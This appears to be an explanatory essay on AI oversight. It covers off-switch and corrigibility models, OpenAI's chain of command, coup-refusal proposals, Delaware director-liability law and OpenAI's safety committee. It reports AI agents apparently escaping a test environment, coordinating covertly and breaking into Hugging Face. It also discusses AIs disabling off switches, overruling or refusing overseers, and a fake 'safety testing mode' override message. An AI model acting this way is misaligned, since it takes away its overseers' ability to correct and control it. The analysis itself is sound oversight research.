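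Suppose the hospital's dosing system is considering a stronger dose for a patient. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the dose will help, which would be worth 10 units, and a 40 percent chance that it will do 20 units of harm. Stopping is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

A perfect reviewer would allow the dose if it would help and block it if it would harm. Waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the system should wait.

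Waiting is still better when the AI is nearly certain. If it were 99 percent sure that the dose would help, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect human, waiting is never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the AI information. A switch that went off at random would give none, so waiting would be no better than the better of the other two options.

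An AI that treats its estimate of the goal as certain has no use for the information in a human's decision to switch it off. It has a reason to disable the off switch if it thinks the human might ever press it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to build in uncertainty about the goal, but only as much as the evidence warrants, because an AI that is too unsure is of little use.

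### One decision and two kinds of bad overseer

Now suppose the reviewer errs with probability e, whether the dose is good or bad. Waiting for her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than stopping if e is below about 0.43. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

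Suppose instead that the reviewer never makes a mistake, but that with probability q she is hostile and deliberately decides the wrong way. A hostile reviewer blocks the dose when it would help and allows it when it would harm, which is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. Waiting is therefore worth

6(1 − q) − 8q = 6 − 14q

The same formula applies to error and hostility, so a 30 percent chance of error makes waiting worth 1.8, and so does a 30 percent chance of hostility. For an isolated decision, the AI needs to know only how likely the overseer is to decide wrongly, whatever her reason.

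Most disloyal overseers do less damage than this one. If the reviewer might be taking a bribe to approve everything, waiting is worth 6 − 8q, and the AI should defer unless the chance of bribery exceeds 75 percent. If she might be blocking everything to obstruct the vendor, waiting is worth 6 − 6q, so it is never worse than stopping.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove a more general condition for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve. Waiting can be the best option only if, on average, the human is less likely to press the off switch when the action is better. Both a saboteur and an honest reviewer who mistakes high risk scores for low ones, and low for high, fail this condition.

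### Where the two failures come apart

Information from the AI can reduce an overseer's errors, but it doesn't help if she is hostile. Suppose the dosing system shows the reviewer the patient's kidney results, which cuts her error rate from 0.3 to 0.15. The value of waiting rises from 1.8 to 3.9. If the problem is instead a 30 percent chance that she is hostile, the value stays at 1.8, because she already knew which doses were harmful.

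Better information helps a hostile reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes do more harm. If loyal and hostile reviewers are equally error-prone, informing a reviewer is still beneficial on average when she is more likely to be loyal than hostile. When she isn't, replacing her matters more to the hospital than improving the screen.

The two failures also have different effects over repeated decisions. Over 100 such doses, a reviewer who errs 30 percent of the time produces a total of about 180 units on average, and usually between 90 and 270. With a 30 percent chance of a permanently hostile reviewer, the average is also 180, but the hospital will get either about 600 or about −800. The hospital can also learn which reviewer it has. If it notices a hostile one after five doses and finds a loyal replacement who makes no errors, the average rises to 579. Replacing the error-prone reviewer with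 another who errs just as often leaves the average at 180.

A clever saboteur would decide correctly until a case was worth the risk of being caught, so she would not give herself away in five doses. Suppose one of the 100 decisions has a hundred times the usual stakes, and compare two reviewers who each get one case in a hundred wrong.

| Reviewer | 99 ordinary decisions | The large decision | Total |
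|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, errs at random 1% of the time | 580 | 586 | 1,166 |
| Hostile, saves her one wrong decision for the large case | 594 | −800 | −206 |

The hostile reviewer has the better record on ordinary cases, so if an AI learned from her record how much to defer to her, its trust would peak just before the decision on which it should trust her least.

A hostile overseer who chooses which cases reach the AI can also make its estimates wrong. If she sends it mostly patients with failing kidneys, so that only 20 percent of the stronger doses would help, approving them all is worth −14 per dose, but the AI still estimates −2.

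The original game leaves all this out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a single decision, and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could learn about the goal in other ways, its incentive to keep the off switch working might be weaker.

### Obeying people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a robot learns over time. At each step, a human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human knows what she values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve those values. The robot doesn't know her values and has to infer them from her orders.

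A robot that infers what a person values from her orders, and acts on that inference, ideally performs at least as well as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if she never gives a wrong order. Any advantage has to come from disobedience, since a robot that follows every order does exactly as well as the person giving them. The less reliable she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from her orders, but the longer this takes, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she values.

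This argument against obedience assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what people might care about. Suppose the reviewer orders a lower dose because the patient lives alone and nobody would notice if he bled. If the dosing system's model of the reviewer's values covers only the drug's benefits and the patient's kidneys, the system will treat her order as a mistake and overrule it, even though she was accounting for a danger that its model omits.

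Milli and colleagues simulated robots that used a model of what a human cares about to decide whether to obey. Robots whose models left out something the human cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Including too many possible human concerns in an AI's model is therefore safer than including too few.

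Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is too narrow. A robot that has seen just one order, and adopts whichever values make that order most likely, should nearly always agree with it. The robot therefore obeys during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, and checks how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to do what the human said. If the two don't nearly always match, the human's orders probably reflect something the robot can't represent, and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

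Their model and the off-switch game both assume that the human and the robot share a goal. The overseer in these models is the principal, so she can be confused but not disloyal. The hospital's reviewer, however, makes decisions on behalf of patients, and if she takes a vendor's bonus, her orders are evidence of what earns her money. An AI that learned from an honest reviewer would correct for her mistakes, but one that learned from this reviewer would become steadily better at serving the vendor.

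### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including being shut down. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for corrigibility in 2015, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates them. The AI must shut down when asked. It must not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and it must not try to get the button pressed. Any AI systems it creates must also respect shutdown commands. In all other respects, it must pursue its normal goal.

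Nayebi proves that no single reward can secure all five requirements in every setting where an AI could tamper with its reward or cause a disaster that the reward fails to penalise. He proposes scoring the AI separately on five things, in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

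Suppose the AI scores +1 for waiting for permission and −1 for acting without it, +1 for honesty and −1 for lying, between −1 and 0 for caution, and between −20 and 20 for the task. Weights of 83 for deference, 43 for the switch, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 1 for the task satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission lowers the AI's weighted total by 2 × 83 = 166. Even if it also raised the scores for truthfulness, caution and the task from lowest to highest, that would add only 84 + 41 + 40 = 165, so the AI always waits for approval.

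Nayebi's AI defers however bad the overseer is, whereas the dosing system in the off-switch game would stop deferring to a reviewer who was wrong half the time. Nayebi's result therefore needs no assumption about the overseer's competence or motives. It also avoids an odd effect that Garber and colleagues found in a version of the game where neither side sees everything, in which giving the human more information could make the AI less willing to defer.

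But an AI that always waits doesn't necessarily do any good. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. If the reviewer is certain to be hostile, a perfectly corrigible dosing system does 8 units of harm per decision on average, and the hospital would be better off without it.

To guarantee that people do not suffer a net loss on average, Nayebi adds conditions from *Human control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). The AI must obey a shutdown command, and shutting it down immediately must not be harmful on average. The human must also be vigilant, switching the AI off whenever its proposed action is worse than stopping, given what she knows. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes *Human control* as also requiring the AI to keep the human well enough informed to know when to stop it.

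Even a fairly incompetent reviewer can be vigilant if she knows her limits. If a reviewer is wrong 45 percent of the time but trusts her own judgment, waiting is worth 6 − 6.3 = −0.3. If she knew how unreliable she was, she would see that even the doses she likes do more harm than good on average and would block them all, making waiting worth 0. A hostile reviewer can't be vigilant, however skilled she is, because she sees that the dose is harmful and lets it through. The vigilance condition assumes good motives, and Nayebi's proof relies on this assumption in the step from obedience to benefit.

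The proof for repeated decisions also requires the AI's lowest expected usefulness to match the most it could achieve in a single step. Few real systems would meet this condition.

Hudson also objects that the off-switch game's result holds only for an AI that is already trying to serve the human, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably. His alternative can start from almost any goal. It gives the AI the reward it would have received for refusing a correction, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the AI and a shutdown halfway would normally reduce that to 4. Under the new goal, the same action earns the AI 10 if it refuses the shutdown and slightly more if it accepts, so it gains nothing by avoiding correction.

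Hudson's AI accepts changes that arrive through designated channels. This protects it against an outsider who has no access to them, but not against a corrupt overseer who controls them.

### Accepting correction above everything else

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility an AI's only overriding aim. Instead of trying to teach it human values, developers would train it to help designated overseers ("principals" in the paper) understand, guide and correct it, and to accept shutdown or a change of goals unconditionally. An AI with any other fixed goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, but one that aims only to be correctable does not, and might even help people find its flaws.

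In one scenario from their sample training text, someone with authority over the AI orders it to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. In the training text, this counts as a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than its overseer's control. In a milder case, the overseer tells the AI to throw out everything in the pantry, and it fails by giving the unexpired cans to a food bank.

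The pantry example is easier to defend because the overseer may know that the cans are contaminated, and because an AI that improves on its orders is hard to predict. The pamphlet is a problem of intent, and no fact the AI might be missing would make it acceptable. Potham and Harms leave that problem to human institutions. They propose certifying overseers for technical competence and ethical grounding, auditing them, and making them legally liable for what they tell an AI to do.

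All of these measures have the weaknesses of vetting and sanctions described in earlier sections. Potham and Harms seem to recognise this, since they also propose technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the overseer commands. That is a sensible precaution, but it means deference is no longer quite unconditional.

### A ranked chain of command

OpenAI gives its models several overseers in a fixed order. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models should behave, calls this the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the current order dates from September 2025, and the changes OpenAI listed for its August 2026 update did not affect it.

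| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | OpenAI, including by messages to the model | Root rules |
| Developer | The company building a product on the model | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product | All of the above |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, such as tone | Anyone, even by implication |

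If the hospital built its dosing system on an OpenAI model, the hospital would be the developer and the reviewer would be a user. She could ask for shorter explanations, but she could not tell the model to ignore the hospital's dosing rules.

The root rules are mostly prohibitions, on things such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. Until September 2025, the top level had the same authority as system messages. It now ranks above them, so even a message from OpenAI cannot switch the rules off. In one of the document's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should drop its policies, and the correct response is still to refuse the prohibited request.

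These rules restrict what anyone may ask for, so the model can usually apply them without guessing at motives. An honest chemist and a terrorist get the same refusal if they ask how to build a bomb. When a request isn't forbidden by these rules, the model should generally assume good intentions. It may push back like a conscientious employee, but should respect the user's final decision.

The chain of command also limits what a model may do when it disagrees. OpenAI rules out evading shutdown, accumulating resources, and enforcing law or morality, including by whistleblowing. Any system the model delegates work to must stop when asked.

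OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company, whose goal is to benefit humanity, does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own judgment. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only instructions they considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them.

This is a fair argument against letting a model overrule its users, but a weaker one against letting it overrule the company itself. A root rule protects people from a bad system message only as long as the people who write the root rules mean well. OpenAI publishes the rules and commits to keeping humanity in control of AI, so outsiders can notice and criticise a change in the text. They would find it much harder to notice a secret change in how the company trained a model.

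### Refusing to help seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about the risk posed by the overseer at the top. They argue that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could do their work instead. They warn of three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

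Replacing human officers with obedient AI could remove a safeguard against illegal orders. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Real officers influence one another, so the true figure would be higher. But 100 copies of one AI model are likely to make the same decision, and if the model obeys its overseer unconditionally, the chance that all of them comply is close to 100 percent.

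Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. On this view, an AI would defer to an overseer who is merely wrong but refuse to help one who is trying to escape everyone else's control, much as the law requires soldiers to obey unwise orders but refuse clearly illegal ones. They also call for audits for secret loyalties and for more than one institution to have access to powerful AI.

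An AI will sometimes find this rule hard to apply. A president who asks for help drafting emergency powers may be responding to a real emergency or preparing to cancel an election. A request to disable the courts' computers is much easier to judge. The rule is safest when it depends on the requested action and on facts such as whether a court has forbidden it, because the AI then has less need to infer the overseer's private intentions.

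### An AI that misjudges its overseer

The main objection to any such exception is that an AI allowed to judge its overseer's motives can misjudge them. It is most likely to do so when it most needs correction, because an AI that is sure of a mistaken belief will treat each correction as evidence against the person making it.

Suppose the dosing system initially puts the probability that the reviewer is hostile at 5 percent. It assumes that a loyal reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and that a hostile one always decides wrongly. The reviewer then blocks a dose. If the system was 60 percent sure that the dose would help, Bayes' rule raises the probability of hostility only to 7 percent. If it was 99 percent sure, the probability rises to 33 percent, and a second such block raises it to 82 percent. If a fault makes the system overconfident, it will therefore conclude that a loyal reviewer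 who catches the fault twice is probably hostile.

Someone could also deceive the AI. A thief who can't persuade the reviewer to approve a dose might forge evidence that the reviewer takes bribes, hoping the AI will then ignore her. OpenAI tries to limit this danger by telling its models not to let a moral argument in a lower-ranking message change how they apply higher-ranking rules.

Defenders of an exception reply that declining to take part is different from resisting correction. When an AI openly declines a task, people can still switch it off, retrain it or give the work to someone else. An AI that resists correction takes those options away. Wrongly declining usually causes a delay, whereas wrongly resisting keeps a faulty AI running when nobody can fix it. The forger in the previous example would get only a refusal from an AI that is allowed to decline but not to resist. If the AI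 were also allowed to resist, it would stop answering to the reviewer.

In the off-switch game, this restriction can lower the expected value of a decision. Suppose the dose has an 80 percent chance of helping, with the same gains and losses as before. Acting without asking is worth 4, and waiting for a reviewer with error rate e is worth 8 − 12e. An AI free to act without asking would bypass the reviewer once e exceeded one third, while an AI that may only wait or decline would keep deferring until e reached two thirds. If the reviewer is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 2, so the restriction loses 2 units per decision. A hospital would probably accept that loss, because the AI's estimate of e may be wrong and the hospital would rather find and replace a bad reviewer than have the AI work around her.

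Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks the models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, but also not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct them.

The distinction is less clear when people depend on the AI. If the dosing system suddenly refuses to process any doses, patients may die. An AI that threatened to stop until its overseer changed her mind would have a veto, like the popular general who threatens to resign. The AI should therefore keep its refusals narrow, make them openly, and not use them to bargain.

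Refusing also gives only limited protection against a determined overseer. Because the AI does not resist correction, someone who controls its training can retrain it until it complies. Refusal therefore helps mainly by delaying the overseer and alerting other people, and it stops a hostile overseer only if she can't retrain the AI without someone else's knowledge and consent.

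## How company law separates honest mistakes from disloyalty

A developer can retrain a model that refuses its orders, so somebody has to oversee the developer. Its board of directors is responsible for part of that oversight. Judges in Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of the largest American companies, have spent decades deciding when directors are liable for their failures. They are lenient towards directors who make honest mistakes and strict towards disloyal ones, for reasons that only partly apply to a board overseeing a dangerous technology.

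### Care and loyalty

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves or anyone else. A breach of care is usually a failure of competence, while a breach of loyalty is usually a failure of intent. Auditors make a similar distinction between error and fraud.

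The business judgment rule protects directors accused of carelessness by presuming that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would benefit the company. Suppose a board studies a market for six months and then spends $500 million on a factory that turns out not to be needed. A shareholder who sues will almost certainly lose, because the judge won't ask whether the factory was a good idea. The shareholder would normally have to show that the board was grossly negligent in how it informed itself, or that it had a conflict of interest.

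Judges rarely find gross negligence, but the Delaware Supreme Court did in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They heard a 20-minute presentation from the chief executive and did not read the merger agreement. The price was nearly 50% above the shares' trading price, and the court did not find that the directors had any motive other than getting a good deal. They still faced personal liability, and the case settled for about $23.5 million.

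In 1986 Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to its corporation law, which lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large companies have done so. Since 2022 companies have also been able to protect some senior officers, though more narrowly. A charter can't waive damages for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. The waiver covers only money, so a judge can still stop a careless decision before the company carries it out.

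Judges look much harder at a decision in which directors have a personal interest. If a director sells her own land to the company, she may have to prove the "entire fairness" of the deal, meaning that both the bargaining and the price were fair. The judge will then examine whether the land was worth what the company paid, which a judge would not do if the company spent $500 million on a factory in which no director had a personal interest.

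Delaware relaxed its conflict rules in March 2025 by amending section 144. Courts now won't review a director's conflicted deal for entire fairness if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if informed, disinterested shareholders freely vote for it. If most of the board has a conflict, the approval or recommendation must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors. A controlling shareholder taking the company private needs approval from both a committee and the other shareholders. The amendment also makes it harder to challenge a listed company's director as biased once the board has found her independent under stock-exchange rules.

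Supporters wanted more predictable law because some well-known companies had left Delaware or were threatening to. Critics thought the change favoured controlling shareholders. More now depends on whether the directors who approve a deal are independent, and the board's own opinion on that question carries more weight.

### Directors who never look

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it does not obviously cover directors who make no decision and fail to notice that employees are breaking the law. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. But he would hold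 them liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a system. He thought such a claim might be the hardest in company law to win.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and settled that the duty involved was loyalty. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions by two men running an investment fraud. The court held that directors are liable for poor oversight if they set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. In either case, liability requires that they knew they were not doing their job. The court treated this as bad faith, and therefore as disloyalty, so a charter cannot waive the damages. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had compliance staff, training and regular reports to the board, even though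 the system had failed.

Disloyalty under Delaware law therefore doesn't require greed. The hospital reviewer who leaves the lab results unopened because she suspects what they contain would count as disloyal under *Stone*, even if nobody had paid her. A reviewer who opens them and misreads them would only be careless.

A monitoring system somewhere in the company is not always enough to protect its directors. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor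 it themselves.

The table assumes that the company's charter waives damages for carelessness.

| What the directors did | How a court treats it | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Made an informed decision that went badly | Business judgment rule | No |
| Made a grossly uninformed decision | Breach of care | No, because of the waiver |
| Approved a deal with one of themselves, without disinterested approval | Review for entire fairness | Yes, if the deal was unfair |
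| Ran a reporting system that missed a problem | No bad faith | No |
| Knowingly ran no system, or ignored its warnings | Bad faith, so a breach of loyalty | Yes |

### Reasons to forgive mistakes

Courts are lenient toward honest mistakes partly because they judge decisions in hindsight. Suppose that 900 boards each make a decision carefully and 5 percent of those decisions end in disaster, while 100 boards decide carelessly and 20 percent of theirs do. Careful boards would then have 45 disasters and careless boards 20. A judge would see only those 65 cases, and would be wrong in 69 percent of them if he or she inferred carelessness from the disaster.

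Liability for mistakes would also make directors too cautious. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of gaining $100 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $50 million, for an average gain of $40 million. A director who owns 0.1 percent of the company can expect to gain $40,000. If she were liable for just 1 percent of any loss, she would also face a 40 percent chance of paying $500,000. She would then lose $160,000 on average, so she would vote against the project. Most shareholders would want her to vote for it, because they spread their money over many companies and can afford an occasional loss.

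Deterrence is another reason to treat honest mistakes differently from disloyalty, because the threat of damages, like the threat of dismissal at the hospital, mostly stops people who know they are doing wrong. It might still make a careless director read the merger agreement, which is the best argument for some liability, but it can't give her better judgment. It can also lead directors to pay for a banker's opinion mainly to show a judge that they have one, instead of thinking the decision through.

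An obvious objection to Delaware law is that it excuses serious incompetence. A surgeon who tries her best but falls below the standard of her profession has to pay damages, while a director who draws a large fee and never understands the business usually doesn't. *Stone* even gives ignorant directors some protection, because a director who knows little about AI is less likely to recognise a warning, and she can't consciously ignore a warning she didn't recognise.

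The law's leniency toward directors' honest mistakes is easier to defend when the people harmed are shareholders, who elect the directors, can sell their shares, and can lose no more than they invested. People whom a dangerous AI model might harm have none of these protections and could lose much more than money. Spreading risk over several AI developers wouldn't help them either, because a catastrophe at any one developer could affect everybody. The argument from hindsight still applies, since a court would find it hard to judge a release decision fairly after a disaster. So a public that depends on a board to oversee an AI developer should rely less on lawsuits and more on making sure beforehand that the directors are able to do the job.

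### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI is a useful case because a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. The foundation appoints the board of the business, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board.

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member but left the committee within months. In a later statement, OpenAI described the committee as independent, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole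 Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not objecting. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI adds a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the public benefit corporation's actions on safety and security.

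The memorandum also changes what loyalty requires. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A director of an ordinary company who gave up profits to protect strangers might have to explain how this helped the shareholders. A director at OpenAI would be disloyal if she approved a risky release to protect revenue, but only mistaken if she approved it because she misread the safety evidence.

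Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to request delays. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. The committee therefore does more than approve every release as proposed, but outsiders can't tell whether its criterion is right because they don't know how many releases deserved a delay. The company may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or the committee may ask only for delays that the company can easily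 accept.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Managers can do this without a committee forcing them to, so the decision is better evidence of the company's caution than of the committee's strength.

### What the directors had to know

The committee faced its hardest test so far in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose members consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, collected the published details in a September report.

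About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They had been using an internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in.

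Under *Caremark* and *Stone*, the directors' liability would depend on what they were told. If nobody told the committee about the June warning, its members look like AmSouth's directors, who had a reporting system that failed. If someone told them and they chose to do nothing, a court might find bad faith. *Marchand* would matter if the committee had no regular way of hearing about trouble in internal testing, since safety is at least as central to an AI developer as food safety is to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. But OpenAI's board has a safety committee, which Blue Bell's lacked, so the directors would probably win, though winning would be little evidence of their competence.

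A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the lawsuit would also need a different plaintiff. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

### Sorting the complaints

Critics of the committee have mixed together several problems that need different solutions. Most of the complaints in the table come from Not For Private Gain. The complaint about staff who are afraid to speak up comes from three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later.

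| Complaint | What is lacking | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The members work part-time and have no known staff of their own | Expertise and time | Engineers who work for the committee |
| The committee may not have heard about earlier escapes | Information | A duty to report incidents to it directly |
| Safety staff are afraid to speak | Information | A protected channel to the committee |
| Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board | Independence | Directors who serve only the nonprofit |
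| Several directors run firms that buy from OpenAI | Independence | Recusal or replacement |
| The PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent | Independence | A decision by someone outside |

Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the committee on 9 September 2026 partly addresses the complaint about expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. If the committee misses a technical danger, the reason is unlikely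 to be that he failed to take it seriously.

But one expert can't read the logs of 1,200 agents in his spare time. The nonprofit can get help, because the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the PBC to supply it with reasonable services, including staff, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff for oversight. If it has none, either the directors don't think they need any, or they haven't pressed the company, which they also govern, to provide them. Employees lent by the PBC would be checking the work of managers who control their careers, so the committee would do better to hire its own staff.

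Kolter's right to information is weaker than it looks. The memorandum entitles him to everything regularly shared with the PBC's board and to any other safety information shared with it, and he can attend its meetings. But if managers don't tell the board about a warning, this clause gives him no right to hear of it. OpenAI says company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, so a committee that heard only about releases would have heard too late. Requiring the company to report any escape from a test environment to the chair within a day would take very little effort.

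Employees are another source of warnings. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI cited a pattern of misconduct in handling information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said managers had told him it was about how he communicated with METR, the research organisation auditing the incident. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and others, the three denied wrongdoing and said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

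Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but the committee can fix its own problem without settling that. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who don't know what is allowed will report less. Korbak and colleagues asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. A way to report directly to Kolter would also help, as long as managers can't see who uses it.

Outside assessors may help more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR and three other organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards. Altman had promised in September to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and many researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds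 Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo generally can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information. Such secrecy may be necessary in a public report, but the committee should get the full version.

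More knowledge can't resolve the complaint about the directors' independence. When Not For Private Gain wrote, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. Christiano appears to fill the second nonprofit-only seat that the states required by late October, since he is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. By the campaign's count, six have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company is a major customer, as are the companies run by David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July.

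The committee looks better than the board. If the four members named in 2024 still serve alongside Christiano, only D'Angelo is among the six. That resembles Delaware's solution for a mostly conflicted board, which is to give the decision to a committee of disinterested directors. But the full board can change the committee's authority. The board must give the California Attorney General advance notice of a material change, but it doesn't need his consent. This weakness matters most in cases such as an AI-enabled coup, where OpenAI's own leaders would be the danger and the committee would obstruct them most.

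One of the states' safeguards addresses the wrong problem. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training so that they know their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. The PBC's own compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers. It would help a director who didn't know what she owed the nonprofit. But Vélez presumably knows, and training doesn't remove the conflict of interest from running a company that is an OpenAI customer.

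Another complaint is harder to classify as an honest mistake or as disloyalty. OpenAI had not changed its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, since April 2025. The policy specified no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger, although OpenAI had promised to add some before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company announced that it would update the policy, after concluding that its Astra models might already have reached it. Perhaps nobody foresaw how fast the models would improve, or perhaps nobody wanted a written standard that might delay a valuable release. The committee's minutes could settle the question by showing whether a member asked for the update and what answer they received.

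### A regulator that relies on the company's facts

The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has much less reason to go easy on OpenAI than directors who do business with it. Voters elect him, OpenAI can't remove him, and he doesn't run one of its customers. He isn't perfectly independent, because OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year, according to the memorandum, and the memorandum's first condition keeps the company's headquarters in California.

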